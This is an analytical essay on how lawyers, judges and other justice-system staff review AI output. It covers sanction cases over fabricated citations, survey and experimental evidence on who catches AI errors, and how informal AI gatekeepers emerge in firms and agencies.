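A second safeguard failed. The court's rules require out-of-state lawyers to work with a local lawyer, who remains responsible for the conduct of the case. The city's local lawyer had let his colleague attach his signature to earlier filings he hadn't read, and he never received these drafts. On the other side, the lead lawyer practised alone and had no AI policy. Her local colleague discussed the substance of the drafts with her but didn't check the citations. Both local lawyers had the authority to stop the filing, but neither knew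 that the lead lawyer on their side had used AI.

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a large firm, Butler Snow, was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* (2025) stresses that the firm was not an under-resourced practice struggling with new technology. In June 2023, it had emailed all its lawyers a warning that AI output could look perfectly researched yet be wholly inaccurate. The firm required lawyers to get written permission before using such tools for research and to check the results fully by traditional methods.

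According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025), a partner used ChatGPT without permission to find supporting cases and added five false citations to two motions. The lawyer who drafted, signed and filed the motions checked the additions only for typing and grammatical errors. He told the court that he didn't normally check citations his supervisors had added. A second partner responded to one motion within about 15 minutes, after looking mainly at the facts and headings because the first partner had already reviewed it.

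The second partner said he wouldn't have expected the drafter to check a senior colleague's authorities, since those usually came from the team's earlier briefs. Skipping that check may have been fairly safe for years. An outside firm later had 28 lawyers check more than 2,400 citations in 330 of the group's filings, and they found no other fabrications. The practice became dangerous when a partner took his cases from ChatGPT and no one who worked on the filing after him knew.

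It also affected the drafter's authority. His signature made him responsible for every citation, but his team's routine treated a supervisor's additions as already verified. Nothing in the order suggests that anyone would have punished him for asking, but checking a boss's citations is awkward when nobody else does it. Butler Snow told the court that it needed to make clear that junior lawyers who sign a filing must verify it, even if a senior lawyer sent it to them. A rule like that makes the check routine, so it no longer implies distrust.

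Judges have had similar failures. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published in October 2025, two federal judges explained why they had withdrawn rulings with serious errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, although his chambers prohibited it. That policy was only oral at the time. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order. His chambers normally put drafts through several levels of review, including citation checks. Both rulings went out before the usual review.

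The two judges had the legal knowledge, the staff and complete authority over their own rulings, but no step in their process prevented them from issuing an unreviewed draft. Wingate later required that drafts get an independent second review and that cited cases be printed, so someone at least has to find each case.

In an April 2026 bankruptcy court motion, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms on Wall Street, misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that didn't exist, according to Legal Cheek. The firm told the judge that it had comprehensive policies and training requirements, but that its lawyers had not followed the policies (Legal IT Insider, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*). Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) adds that the firm hadn't properly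 reviewed the citations.

Wilbur reported in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (2026) that the errors were in an emergency motion. The firm's lawyers may therefore have been short of time, but its published explanation doesn't establish that. Opposing lawyers found the errors, as they had in *Johnson*.

### Is this just bad lawyering?

One could object that these cases have little to do with AI oversight, because lawyers have always had to read what they cite, these lawyers didn't, and no employer should have to provide special conditions for such a basic duty. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) partly supports this view. It concludes that in every documented instance a technical failure led to a more serious human ethical failure. The judge in *Johnson* observed that even a spot check would quickly have revealed the problem.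 In one of the motions, all four added citations were false, so checking any one of them would have been enough.

The objection is correct that any of these lawyers could have looked up a case without knowing error rates or taking a course on language models. These failures are also evidence that policies, training and ample resources are not enough for review to work.

Institutions can still act. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* also argues that false output from AI is a foreseeable engineering risk, and so are careless reviewers. An employer that knows some of its lawyers will skip a check can require proof of the check before anyone files the document. Butler Snow promised to do this after the scandal, with a review of whether every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. Its earlier policy told lawyers to check but apparently had no step that would stop a filing if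 they hadn't.

Ordinary carelessness also has worse consequences when AI supplies the material, because a chatbot may cite a case that doesn't exist, while a citation copied unread from a colleague's old brief usually refers to a real one. Slaw argues that many litigators relied on inherited citations and summaries long before ChatGPT, and that AI has exposed the habit. Butler Snow's routine fits this description.

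The public cases are also a skewed sample. Courts write about citations to invented cases because they are embarrassing and easy to prove. If a careful lawyer misses a controlling precedent because her firm gave her an hour for a day's research, there may be no sanction or published order. The public cases may therefore overstate the role of carelessness in AI-assisted work and understate the role of time pressure. They also can't be used to measure how often policies succeed, because nobody reports a false citation that a lawyer removed before filing.

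### Can penalties make oversight effective?

An obvious way to stop lawyers from skipping easy checks is to punish them more severely. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking because the sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to reputation they risk by not checking outweigh the effort of doing it. This is probably true of many lawyers, whose careful work is not publicly recorded.

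Other lawyers seem harder to deter. The plaintiff's lead lawyer in *Withers* apologised in court in January 2026, and in March, in another case, she filed two documents that cited nonexistent authorities. The judge in *Johnson* wrote that reprimands and modest fines had not been enough, and she removed three lawyers from the case. In *Withers*, the court removed all four lawyers and barred the two lead lawyers from taking cases in the district for two years. Steptoe reports that five days earlier the Ninth Circuit had suspended two immigration lawyers in a similar matter.

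It is too early to tell whether the tougher penalties work. EDRM cited a worldwide count of 234 cases of AI-invented citations in July 2025, and Williams cites more than 2,293 from the same database about a year later. But AI use grew over that period, and presumably more people were looking for false citations, so the count can't show whether the average lawyer became more or less careful.

Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, ask whether harsh sanctions are justified when the substantive harm is typically small, and urge courts to distinguish recklessness from honest mistakes. This distinction also affects whether lawyers report their errors. A lawyer who expects to lose her career over any AI error has a reason to hide one, and if she does, her colleagues won't learn where the tool failed. Courts can reduce this risk by rewarding candour, as the *Withers* court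 did when it gave the two local lawyers credit for reporting themselves to the state bar.

Bauer analyses a different kind of penalty, which a company promises by contract to pay if the human oversight it sells is ineffective. A client can't tell from a finished report whether the expert who reviewed it could catch the AI's errors, and a training certificate is weak evidence of that. A promise to pay is better evidence, because a company with poor reviewers would expect to pay more often.

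The promised payment has to be larger than the client's loss, because clients can't prove every failure. In Bauer's notation, it must be at least *v*/*θ*, where *v* is the value at stake and *θ* is the probability that the client can establish a failure. If €100,000 is at stake and clients can prove half of all failures, the company must promise €200,000 to cover their losses on average. The probability falls when the checker and the original system use the same AI model, since both may make the same mistake. If it falls to 40%, the promised payment must rise to €250,000.

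Courts may refuse to enforce such a payment as a penalty. English courts have allowed sums above the actual loss since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), provided they aren't out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer asks what would happen if courts recognised preserving human oversight as such an interest, though he knows of no court that has done so. In his model, courts recognise the interest only if a market for credible oversight exists, and that market can form only if companies expect courts to enforce the payments.

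The model can therefore settle in one of two states. Either courts enforce only ordinary compensation and the market never forms, or they enforce larger payments and it does. Bauer puts the dividing line for England at 1.77 times the actual loss. If insurers withdraw enough AI liability cover for long enough, the market can fall below that line, and it doesn't recover when the cover returns.

These results follow from the assumptions in Bauer's model, and he took its numbers from legal sources and his own earlier work instead of estimating them from data. He also discloses that he runs a compliance consultancy, the kind of business that might benefit if clients paid for certified oversight. The model doesn't address whether fear of a fine makes a lawyer check more citations. It also doesn't cover invented cases, because Bauer excludes work that anyone can verify mechanically.

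The reasoning is more useful for errors of omission. If clients discover and prove only one missing precedent in four, the firm pays ordinary compensation for about a quarter of the harm. It then has too little financial reason to give its reviewers the extra research hours they need to find the other three.

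## How unequal is the capacity to review AI output?

Research time, database subscriptions and second readers all cost money, so large firms and well-funded courts probably review AI output better than public defenders or people without a lawyer. This is hard to confirm because there seem to be no published figures on how many AI errors these groups catch. Most studies measure whether people use AI, whether they have been trained, or how they feel about it, rather than how well they find its mistakes. A judge who never uses AI may be better at finding its mistakes in a lawyer's brief than a colleague who uses it every day.

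### American federal judges

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges in four types of federal court, and 112 responded. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, which 30% reported.

Of the 108 judges who answered the question about training, about 29% had attended AI training provided by the court administration, and another 10% had been offered it but hadn't gone. The rest said they hadn't been offered any or weren't sure. Attendance was 40% (12 of 30) among magistrate judges, who handle many preliminary matters, and 37% (11 of 30) among bankruptcy judges, but only 17% (7 of 42) among district judges, who preside over federal trials. These percentages are rough because the groups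 are small. Nearly a quarter of the district judges didn't know whether training was available, so better publicity might close part of the gap.

The question covered only training from the court administration, and some judges may have learned about AI elsewhere. Almost four-fifths of the sample didn't reply. If judges interested in AI were more likely to answer, the true rates of use and attendance are probably lower.

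Fifteen judges reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly, but said a few questions later that they didn't use AI in their work. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges may have made a mistake or used AI too rarely to count it. Some may also not think of an AI feature in a familiar research platform as AI. Those judges would have no particular reason to check its output for AI errors.

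Some judges also didn't know whether their staff used AI, and 24.1% had no official policy on it. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the AI memo cited were fake. The clerk was unusually well placed to judge the result because she had just researched the question herself.

### Role, age and gender

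A German survey gives a more detailed breakdown by role, but it concerns digital forensics, the recovery and analysis of evidence from phones and computers. Forensic reports and AI output raise a similar problem for judges, who have to rely on technical work they couldn't have done themselves. For *Exploring Usability and Legal Practice*, Hoppmann, Lassak and colleagues (2026) questioned 101 people in the justice system of North Rhine-Westphalia, of whom 44.6% had attended relevant training in the past five years.

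| Role | Respondents | Attended forensics training | Knew of an in-house forensics expert | Aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 15 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Prosecutors | 46 | 16 | 17 | 6 |
| Investigators | 12 | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Executives, mostly senior prosecutors | 10 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

German criminal judges must investigate the facts on their own initiative and decide what the evidence proves, yet they had the least help in questioning it. Fifteen volunteers are too few for a reliable percentage, and courts may distribute AI training differently. But the survey shows that training can go mainly to the people who produce technical evidence rather than to those who judge it.

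Prosecutors with an in-house expert rated their agency much higher on knowledge and on handling digital evidence than prosecutors without one rated theirs, but not significantly higher on resources. These ratings are opinions rather than test results, and the agencies with experts may have been better in other ways. Still, a reviewer who can ask a knowledgeable colleague may not need to master everything herself.

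The table gives little support to the idea that older professionals miss out on training. Most of the executives were 50 or over and most had attended a course, while the prosecutors were much younger and only about a third had. But the executives were also more senior, which may have made it easier for them to get a place, so the table can't separate the effect of age from that of rank.

Hoppmann and colleagues chose not to ask about gender because the groups were so small that the answer might have identified someone. No published study appears to compare how often male and female lawyers, or older and younger ones, catch AI errors. Employers therefore have no good basis for assuming that younger staff can review AI output without help. A junior lawyer may know the tool better than a senior one but know less about the law, and the mammography experiment described earlier found that experience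 helped most when the AI was wrong.

### Differences between countries

In a 2023 survey by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, 44% of people working in justice systems already used AI tools for their work. UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) adds that only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided AI training. UNDP, the UN's development agency, restates this as 9% having "received any institutional training or guidance", but respondents may not have received the guidelines or attended the training their organisation provided. The 9% also combines training with guidelines, so it isn't the share of people who had been trained.

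According to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*, the survey received over 500 responses from 96 countries. That is an average of about five per country, too few to rank countries, and the survey is now three years old.

UNDP also reports that 67% of countries score below 25 out of 100 on responsible AI governance, and that a third of adults in Southeast Asia are digitally excluded. These figures measure rules and access to technology, which are relevant to whether a reviewer will get support. But a country with weak AI laws may still have lawyers who check their citations carefully.

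Research on lawyers in poorer countries is thin. Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, invited about 400 Nigerian lawyers from a WhatsApp group to answer questions online, of whom 27 did, and held a discussion with seven others. The lawyers had limited confidence in Nigerian institutions' ability to govern AI. This is a small, self-selected group's opinion of their institutions, and we can't infer from it whether they would notice an invented Nigerian precedent.

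### Public defenders and legal aid

Public defenders represent people in criminal cases who can't afford a lawyer. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people with experience of this work in the United States. All had some experience with AI tools and several had attended AI training, but 59% had not used AI professionally. The interviews revealed barriers to using AI, some of which would also make its output harder to review.

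Cost is the clearest example. One contract defender couldn't afford Westlaw and relied on the free database that came with state bar membership. Even without using AI, this lawyer could have to review its output, because the prosecution's brief may contain AI errors. As Liu and colleagues noted, public collections often lack official page numbers, so some of those errors would be hard to confirm.

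Some defender offices allow only AI tools from the big legal publishers, while others have no formal rules and give their lawyers general advice to be cautious. Defenders on contract don't have to follow office rules, but they have no office to pay for a tool or test it. A county office can do both, but its defenders have to wait for the county to approve the expense.

Confidentiality was the main concern for everyone interviewed. The defenders wouldn't put information that identified a client into an AI system without formal approval or a rigorous confidentiality check. This is sensible, but a lawyer who can test a tool only on invented facts won't find out how well it summarises 40 hours of real jail calls.

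Time is even scarcer. Cheong and colleagues cite caseloads of up to 1,000 clients for some defenders in Louisiana. At that caseload, a defender who works 2,000 hours a year would have two hours for each client, half the time needed to check the 40 citations in the earlier example. Several offices were too overloaded to take part in the interviews, so the study may understate the problem. Six of the 17 participants were also law professors, who presumably have more time to think about AI than most defenders.

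Legal aid lawyers, who help poor people with civil cases, have adopted AI quickly. Williams cites a 2024 survey in Illinois in which 90% of legal aid professionals reported little or no AI use. In another source from a year later, 74% reported using it. Because the sources differ, the increase may partly reflect who answered. Neither figure shows whether legal aid programmes gave their staff more time to check the output.

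Better-paid lawyers often lack training too. Williams cites a survey of professionals in which nearly half of the law firm respondents reported no AI policy, and most had received no training in generative AI. A large firm can usually pay for databases and second readers, but it may not teach its lawyers how AI tools fail.

### People who represent themselves

Self-represented litigants have the least capacity to review AI output but may face the same duties as lawyers. Where a New York judge has adopted the model rule, a tenant who uses a chatbot to answer an eviction claim signs the same certificate as a lawyer. The chatbot may be the only help the tenant has, since low-income Americans receive no help or too little for 92% of their civil legal problems, according to research that Williams cites.

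A self-represented litigant can search the internet for a case name, but without legal training she will struggle to tell whether a real decision supports her argument. Williams found no research on whether such litigants can judge the quality of AI-written legal text. Some judges report that AI has improved the organisation of these litigants' filings but not the arguments. This may make review harder for everyone, because readers used to be able to take a muddled filing as a sign that its legal argument might be muddled too.

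AI may also have increased the number of these filings. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports on a study of federal courts, which found that by the second quarter of 2025, self-represented plaintiffs were generating 158% more docket entries per court in the first 180 days of their cases than before generative AI. The study found no such effect in fields that need sustained specialist knowledge, such as patent law. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* identifies the study as a working draft by Shah and Levy.

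One would expect that pattern if chatbots made simple claims easier to write, but the timing alone can't prove that AI was the cause. The study found little change in how cases ended. AI may have made it easier to sue without making it easier to win. Or it may have helped each litigant a little while drawing in people with weaker claims, leaving the average result unchanged. The study measures use and activity, not whether litigants can tell when a draft is wrong.

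### Which lawyers file AI errors?

Public records of AI mistakes come closer to measuring skill, because they show errors that a reviewer failed to stop. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a database of court cases that involve false material from AI. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, October 2025) analysed 114 American cases from the database involving lawyers or their staff. Of the 129 firms and government offices in those cases, 50.4% were solo practices and 39.5% were firms with two to 25 lawyers.

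This does not show that lawyers in small firms are worse reviewers. If small firms write 90% of all court filings, we would expect them to account for about 90% of the errors even if every lawyer were equally careful. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices. The table below shows how much the conclusion depends on the missing figure, small firms' share of all filings.

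| If firms with up to 25 lawyers write this share of filings | Their rate of known AI errors, compared with everyone else's |
|---|---|
| 90% | The same |
| 80% | 2.25 times as high |
| 70% | 3.9 times as high |
| 50% | 9 times as high |

The share of filings is a better basis for comparison than the share of lawyers, since many lawyers in large firms negotiate contracts and never go to court. The share of filings written with AI would be better still, because if small firms use AI more often than large firms, they could have more errors per filing even if they check as carefully.

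The database also includes only errors that somebody noticed, connected with AI and raised in court. Suppose small firms write 80% of filings, but opponents are twice as likely to notice their errors as those of large firms, perhaps because small firms more often face a large firm with staff to check every citation. Small firms' true error rate would then be about 1.1 times that of large firms. If opponents were half as likely to notice small firms' errors, it would be 4.5 times that of large firms.

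Errors that a large firm catches before filing are also missing from the database, but this doesn't make the comparison unfair, because review is supposed to catch errors before they reach the court. A lawyer who practises alone has no colleague to check her work, so more of her errors plausibly get through. Pfefferkorn points out that busy caseloads, illness and caring for relatives can also compete for her attention. The data can't show how large the difference is.

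Five lawyers also affect the count because they appeared in more than one case. One of them was called out in four cases within 30 days. All five worked alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, for instance from the lack of a website.

Buying a specialist tool doesn't solve the problem. The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, but Westlaw tools appeared in six and Lexis tools in three. We can't tell from these numbers which tool is safest, because we don't know how many lawyers used each one.

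Pfefferkorn excluded self-represented litigants from her analysis, but the same download contained 160 American cases that involved them, more than involved lawyers. Cheong and colleagues report a similar balance from April 2026, when self-represented litigants accounted for 803 of the database's 1,345 incidents (about 60%), lawyers for 509 and judges for 16. Self-represented litigants presumably write far fewer than 60% of court filings, so they probably file AI errors at a higher rate than lawyers. However, judges may also catch more of their errors if they read their filings with more suspicion.

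### Does AI narrow the gap?

If AI helps weak lawyers more than strong ones, unequal capacity might matter less over time. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) tested whether it does, using law students at the University of Minnesota in the summer of 2023. The students watched about two hours of training videos on GPT-4 and did some exercises, then drafted a complaint that starts a lawsuit, a contract, a page of an employee handbook and a legal memo for a client. The researchers randomly split them into two groups, each of which used GPT-4 for two of the tasks and no AI for the other two. Fifty-nine students completed the experiment, and the researchers graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

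| Task | Change in average grade with GPT-4 (scale to 4.0) | Spread of grades without GPT-4 | Spread of grades with GPT-4 | Change in time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | 0.59 | 0.50 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | 0.56 | 0.40 | −32.1% |
| Employee handbook | +0.07 | 0.41 | 0.39 | −21.1% |
| Client memo | −0.07 | 0.69 | 0.76 | −11.8% |

Only the improvement on the contract was statistically significant. On the tasks where GPT-4 helped most, the weakest students gained the most and students who already wrote well gained little. Choi and colleagues conclude that AI has an "equalizing effect" and may promote equality in the profession.

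The spread column (the standard deviation, a measure of how far grades typically lie from the average) fits this conclusion for only some tasks. The spread fell by 29% on the contract and by less on the complaint, but it rose by 10% on the client memo, which required students to read four cases and advise on a legal risk. With about 30 students in each group, all these changes could be due to chance, but they give no sign that AI levelled performance on the memo, the task that depended most on legal analysis.

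*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), an earlier study of law exams, reported that GPT-4 narrowed the gap between students. It helped those at the bottom of the class, but those at the top did worse with it.

*AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 successor by Schwarcz, Cleveland and colleagues, tested newer tools. It randomly assigned students to work with Vincent AI (a legal tool that retrieves sources), with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports a sample of 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan. Better tools may raise the quality of students' work, but an average improvement doesn't show whether the students could recognise a bad answer.

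A 2026 trial with about 100 students comes closer to testing review. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* explains that one group used AI to write a memo summarising a set of legal materials, while the other worked without it. Both groups then answered questions and wrote a second memo without AI, before using AI to revise that memo. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that the students who had used AI at the start also did better when they worked without it. This suggests that AI can help people understand the law they will later have to check.

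The results were less encouraging when students used AI to revise their memos. Weaker memos often improved, but stronger ones sometimes got worse, apparently because students let AI replace their own careful reasoning. The students whose good memos got worse knew the law fairly well, but they still accepted changes they should have rejected.

Luck in the first grades may explain part of this pattern, as with the tutorial scores discussed earlier. Everyone revised with AI, so there was no unaided group for estimating how much luck contributed.

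### Why better drafts do not show better review

People who produce equally good work with an AI tool may not be equally able to review its output. Suppose two associates use the same tool to draft a contract. One would have written a poor contract alone and the other a good one, but with the tool both hand in good contracts. The following week, the tool leaves the clause that limits the client's liability out of both drafts. The stronger associate notices because she knows that such a contract needs one, while the weaker associate files the draft without it.

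Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, puts the result from Choi and colleagues more bluntly: "AI made weak performers look adequate." If that is right, AI can also hide the difference between weak and strong performers from an employer. A poor draft used to show a partner that its writer needed help, but now she may see the problem only when the tool fails.

The design of the 2023 experiment also limits what it can show about review. The researchers supplied the legal elements for the complaint, the terms of the contract and the cases for the memo. Only the handbook required legal research, so the students had few opportunities to cite an invented case or miss an authority. Their grades also measured the finished work as a whole, not how many of GPT-4's mistakes they found and corrected.

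Students correctly identified the tasks on which GPT-4 had helped most, which is useful because lawyers have to decide when to use a tool. But the researchers analysed the survey by group, and a group can be right on average about a tool's strengths even if many of its members miss errors in their own drafts.

Choi and colleagues describe an experiment with management consultants that shows the same problem. On tasks that suited it, AI raised the performance of the weaker half of the consultants by 43% and the stronger half by 17%. On a problem that suited it less well, consultants who adopted its output blindly did worse than those without AI. In the knee MRI experiment too, specialists and other clinicians had similar averages but differed much more in how often the AI misled them.

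### Comparing judges' overrides

Courts could measure differences in review skill more directly where judges use risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit a crime if released before trial. Every judge in a court may have the same power to override the score, but whether her overrides improve decisions depends on her noticing something relevant that the score leaves out.

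Suppose two judges each release 100 defendants whose scores were high enough to keep them in jail, and that 30 of 100 such defendants chosen at random would miss a hearing. If 15 of the first judge's defendants miss a hearing, she is probably choosing her exceptions well. If 45 of the second judge's do, he would have done better choosing at random. Counting overrides would make the two judges look equally independent.

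The comparison is fair only if both judges see similar defendants, which is likely when a court assigns cases at random. It also works better for releases than for detentions, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have attended his hearing. Researchers have to estimate that from similar defendants whom more lenient judges released. A judge who is good at predicting missed hearings may still be bad at spotting a misdescribed precedent, so a court would have to test her on that separately.

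## Do some professionals become gatekeepers while others lose their say?

When people in an office think a colleague is good with AI, they take their questions to that person. This is sensible and often harmless, but it may also give that colleague control over how everyone uses and checks AI, while the others still sign the documents. The competence divide would then affect who makes decisions as well as who catches errors.

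### How a helpful colleague becomes a gatekeeper

A hypothetical firm of 40 lawyers buys an AI drafting tool and gives everyone a login. One associate spends her evenings trying it out and learns that it handles contracts well but often misstates the facts of older cases. Colleagues hear that she understands it and start sending her their questions.

She learns a little more about where the tool fails from each question, while the colleague who sent it learns less than he would have by working out the answer himself. After a year, she has seen several hundred of the tool's mistakes, and most of her colleagues have seen a handful. When the licence comes up for renewal, the managing partner asks her which product to buy, because nobody else can compare them. In a one-page checklist for reviewing AI drafts, she also tells lawyers to look up every cited case and compare every quotation with its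 source.

The checklist is decent, but it doesn't cover missing precedents, because she works mainly on contracts and rarely sees the problem. Her colleagues follow it, sign their briefs and believe they have reviewed them properly. A partner who suspects the checklist isn't thorough enough would have to argue with the only person who knows the tool, without any evidence.

The associate is now a de facto gatekeeper. She chooses the tool and has decided what counts as adequate checking, though nobody gave her that authority. The partner is a sidelined professional, but the court will hold him responsible, not her, if his brief omits a controlling case. Each step that led to this arrangement was reasonable, and she may not have wanted the role.

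The process could also have stopped early. If colleagues had sat beside her while she answered their questions, they would have learned too. A shared record of the tool's errors would have given the partner evidence to use in an argument, and a second person who knew the tool could have challenged the checklist.

To test this among lawyers, researchers would need to follow a firm or court for a year or more. They would record who asks whom for help and who chooses the tools, and periodically check whether the people who sign could recognise a bad tool or checklist. Four sources come close, but none does all of this. An article on electronic discovery concerns lawyers but rests largely on its authors' experience. In a long study of Dutch police staff, researchers observed a similar process as it happened, but in another profession. Interviews with American public defenders concern the courts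 but give only one side's account. A study of a sales organisation is the furthest from law.

### Electronic discovery as a precedent

In American civil lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents before trial, a stage called discovery. When businesses moved to email, discovery came to involve huge collections of electronic files, and somebody had to know how to preserve, search and sort them. According to *Force Multiplier?* (Artigliere, Horrigan and Jones, 2026), specialist lawyers, consultants and vendors took over much of this work because trial lawyers and judges already had full workloads and practical courses in it reached only a small part of the profession.

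Artigliere and colleagues consider this a rational response to a real need. But they argue that, over time, trial lawyers and judges stopped engaging directly with discovery and left it to these specialists. Control over how the evidence developed spread among people outside the core trial team, while ethical responsibility remained with the judge and the lawyers who appeared in court.

This mattered because discovery is expensive and influences how most cases settle. Technology-assisted review ranks documents by likely relevance, so a party with a good ranking system sees the important ones first and can plan its strategy earlier. A trial lawyer who doesn't understand the ranking can't tell whether a specialist's choice of settings has caused an awkward email to be ranked last. Lawyers and courts had some protection because they could use statistical sampling to check the result without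 understanding the software.

The precedent closely matches the last stage of the mechanism, in which control moves and responsibility stays where it was, but the evidence for it is weaker. Artigliere and colleagues state openly that they base their assessment on more than two decades of teaching and observing electronic discovery. They do not measure how often specialists made choices that a trial lawyer would have rejected, or whether cases ended worse as a result. Artigliere is a retired Florida judge and Jones is a litigator, so they know the courtroom well, while Horrigan works for Relativity, which sells electronic discovery software. People who have taught a subject for that long may also overestimate how much others are harmed by not knowing it.

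Some judges were an exception in their account. Federal magistrate judges handled most discovery disputes and developed expertise in discovery, as did some district judges. Regular practice apparently kept these judges involved, which suggests that people lose their say partly because they rarely have to use it.

Artigliere and colleagues think generative AI could even reverse the process. A trial lawyer can now ask an AI tool for a timeline of events, test a theory against the documents and follow up on anything odd, without waiting for a specialist. That would give her back some control, provided she can tell when the timeline leaves out an important meeting. If she can't, she is relying on a summary she can't check, with no specialist to question about it.

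### Do bans on AI widen the divide?

After lawyers began citing AI-invented cases in court filings, some firms and courts banned AI or restricted it heavily. Artigliere and colleagues argue that bans widen the gap in competence between lawyers, because organisations with money and technical staff continue to build their skills. Elsewhere, the more careful lawyers obey the ban and never learn how the tools work, while others use AI secretly, without training, supervision or anyone checking their work.

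A ban with exceptions can also create more official gatekeepers, because somebody has to decide who gets an exception. If only the lawyers with permission learn the tool, only they will be able to advise on the next request for an exception.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Artigliere and colleagues cite a LinkedIn essay for the claim that lawyers keep using AI in secret, and add that it is unrealistic to expect overworked lawyers to wait. Two of the failures described earlier fit their account. A Butler Snow partner used ChatGPT without the written permission his firm required, and an intern used it in Judge Neals's chambers despite a prohibition. These cases show that some people break bans, but a ban's effect depends heavily on how many people obey it, which the cases can't show.

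Suppose 60 lawyers at a firm use an AI tool openly. Each receives ten seriously wrong statements from it a year, and the firm's review catches 80% of them, so 120 errors get through. The firm then bans the tool. If 20 lawyers keep using it in secret and, without a second reader, catch only 40% of the errors, 120 still get through. If only ten keep using it, 60 get through. The ban then halves the number of missed errors, even though these lawyers catch a much smaller share than the firm's review did.

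The same ban has also left 50 lawyers with no experience of the tool, so a ban can reduce errors now but widen the competence divide later. That divide matters even if the firm never lifts the ban, because its lawyers still have to read briefs that their opponents wrote with AI. The firm could reduce this harm by having its lawyers practise on AI drafts with planted errors, which doesn't require anyone to use AI for a client.

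Artigliere and colleagues cite the 2023 experiment with Minnesota law students as evidence that training can narrow the divide, but it measured the quality of finished drafts, not how well students reviewed them. They also report that participants who relied blindly on AI did worse than those who questioned and edited its output, but that finding seems to come from the experiment with management consultants.

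Caryn Sandler, the chief knowledge and innovation officer of the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, shares the worry. *AI is splitting the legal profession in two* (Neilson, 2026) reports that she expects a widening gap between lawyers who adopt AI properly and those who don't, though she offers no figures. Her job title shows that at least one firm has made expertise in such tools a formal responsibility.

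### Police staff who replaced the predictions

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) draws on 31 months of fieldwork to describe how influence shifted at a Dutch police department that had introduced software to predict crime. The software estimated where and when offences such as burglary were likely, and showed the results as coloured squares on a map.

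Police managers were supposed to use these predictions to decide where to send officers, but they showed little interest in the map. The task of explaining it went to a group of intelligence officers, office staff of fairly low status who had mostly looked up information in databases for other people.

At first, they acted as messengers. They clicked through the map and gave the managers a list of every prediction. The managers found the lists too long and too vague to use, since nothing on the map explained why a burglary was likely on a particular street.

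To interpret the predictions, the intelligence officers then asked the data scientists who had built the system why it marked certain squares. The data scientists could tell them which variables the model used, but not which ones had produced a particular prediction. The intelligence officers had more success learning about police work. They asked local officers about the locks, street lighting and people in an area, and became much better at judging what managers needed.

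Finally, they became curators. They still couldn't explain the predictions, so they replaced them with their own judgements, based on their searches of police records. One intelligence officer said managers practically always followed their recommendations.

As in the law firm example, a small group dealt with the tool on everyone else's behalf, learned what colleagues wanted, and came to decide what reached the people in charge. The managers remained responsible for the decisions, but unless someone told them, they could not know whether a recommendation came from the software, a database search or an intelligence officer's hunch.

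Unlike the associate, who became influential because she understood the tool, the intelligence officers never understood it. They became influential because they worked between managers who didn't want to look at the software and data scientists who rarely spoke to managers. A firm therefore shouldn't assume that its unofficial AI expert understands the tool. She may know only slightly more than her colleagues, who can't judge how much more she knows.

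It is also unclear whether the outcome was bad. The intelligence officers rejected predictions they couldn't explain and used evidence they could explain, which is arguably what good reviewers should do. But they may have discarded many accurate predictions. Waardenburg and colleagues documented how influence shifted, but this kind of fieldwork can't establish whose predictions were better. The managers also gave up part of their say by choice, since they could have rejected the recommendations or learned to read the map.

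### When people only pretend to go along

Authority can also shift because people avoid an open argument. *Make way for the algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) reports on a study of a sales organisation that introduced an algorithmic technology. People who disliked the change pretended to comply while trying to avoid it in practice. Other people's support for the technology was equally symbolic. The pretence and the support reinforced each other, and the organisation ended up changing fully, from valuing a deep understanding of customers gained through personal contact to relying on a model's predictions from large datasets.

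Pachidi and colleagues explain this with the idea of a "regime of knowing", a shared sense of what is worth knowing, how to find it out and who has the authority to decide. When an organisation starts to value a different kind of knowledge, people who have it may gain authority even if their job descriptions stay the same.

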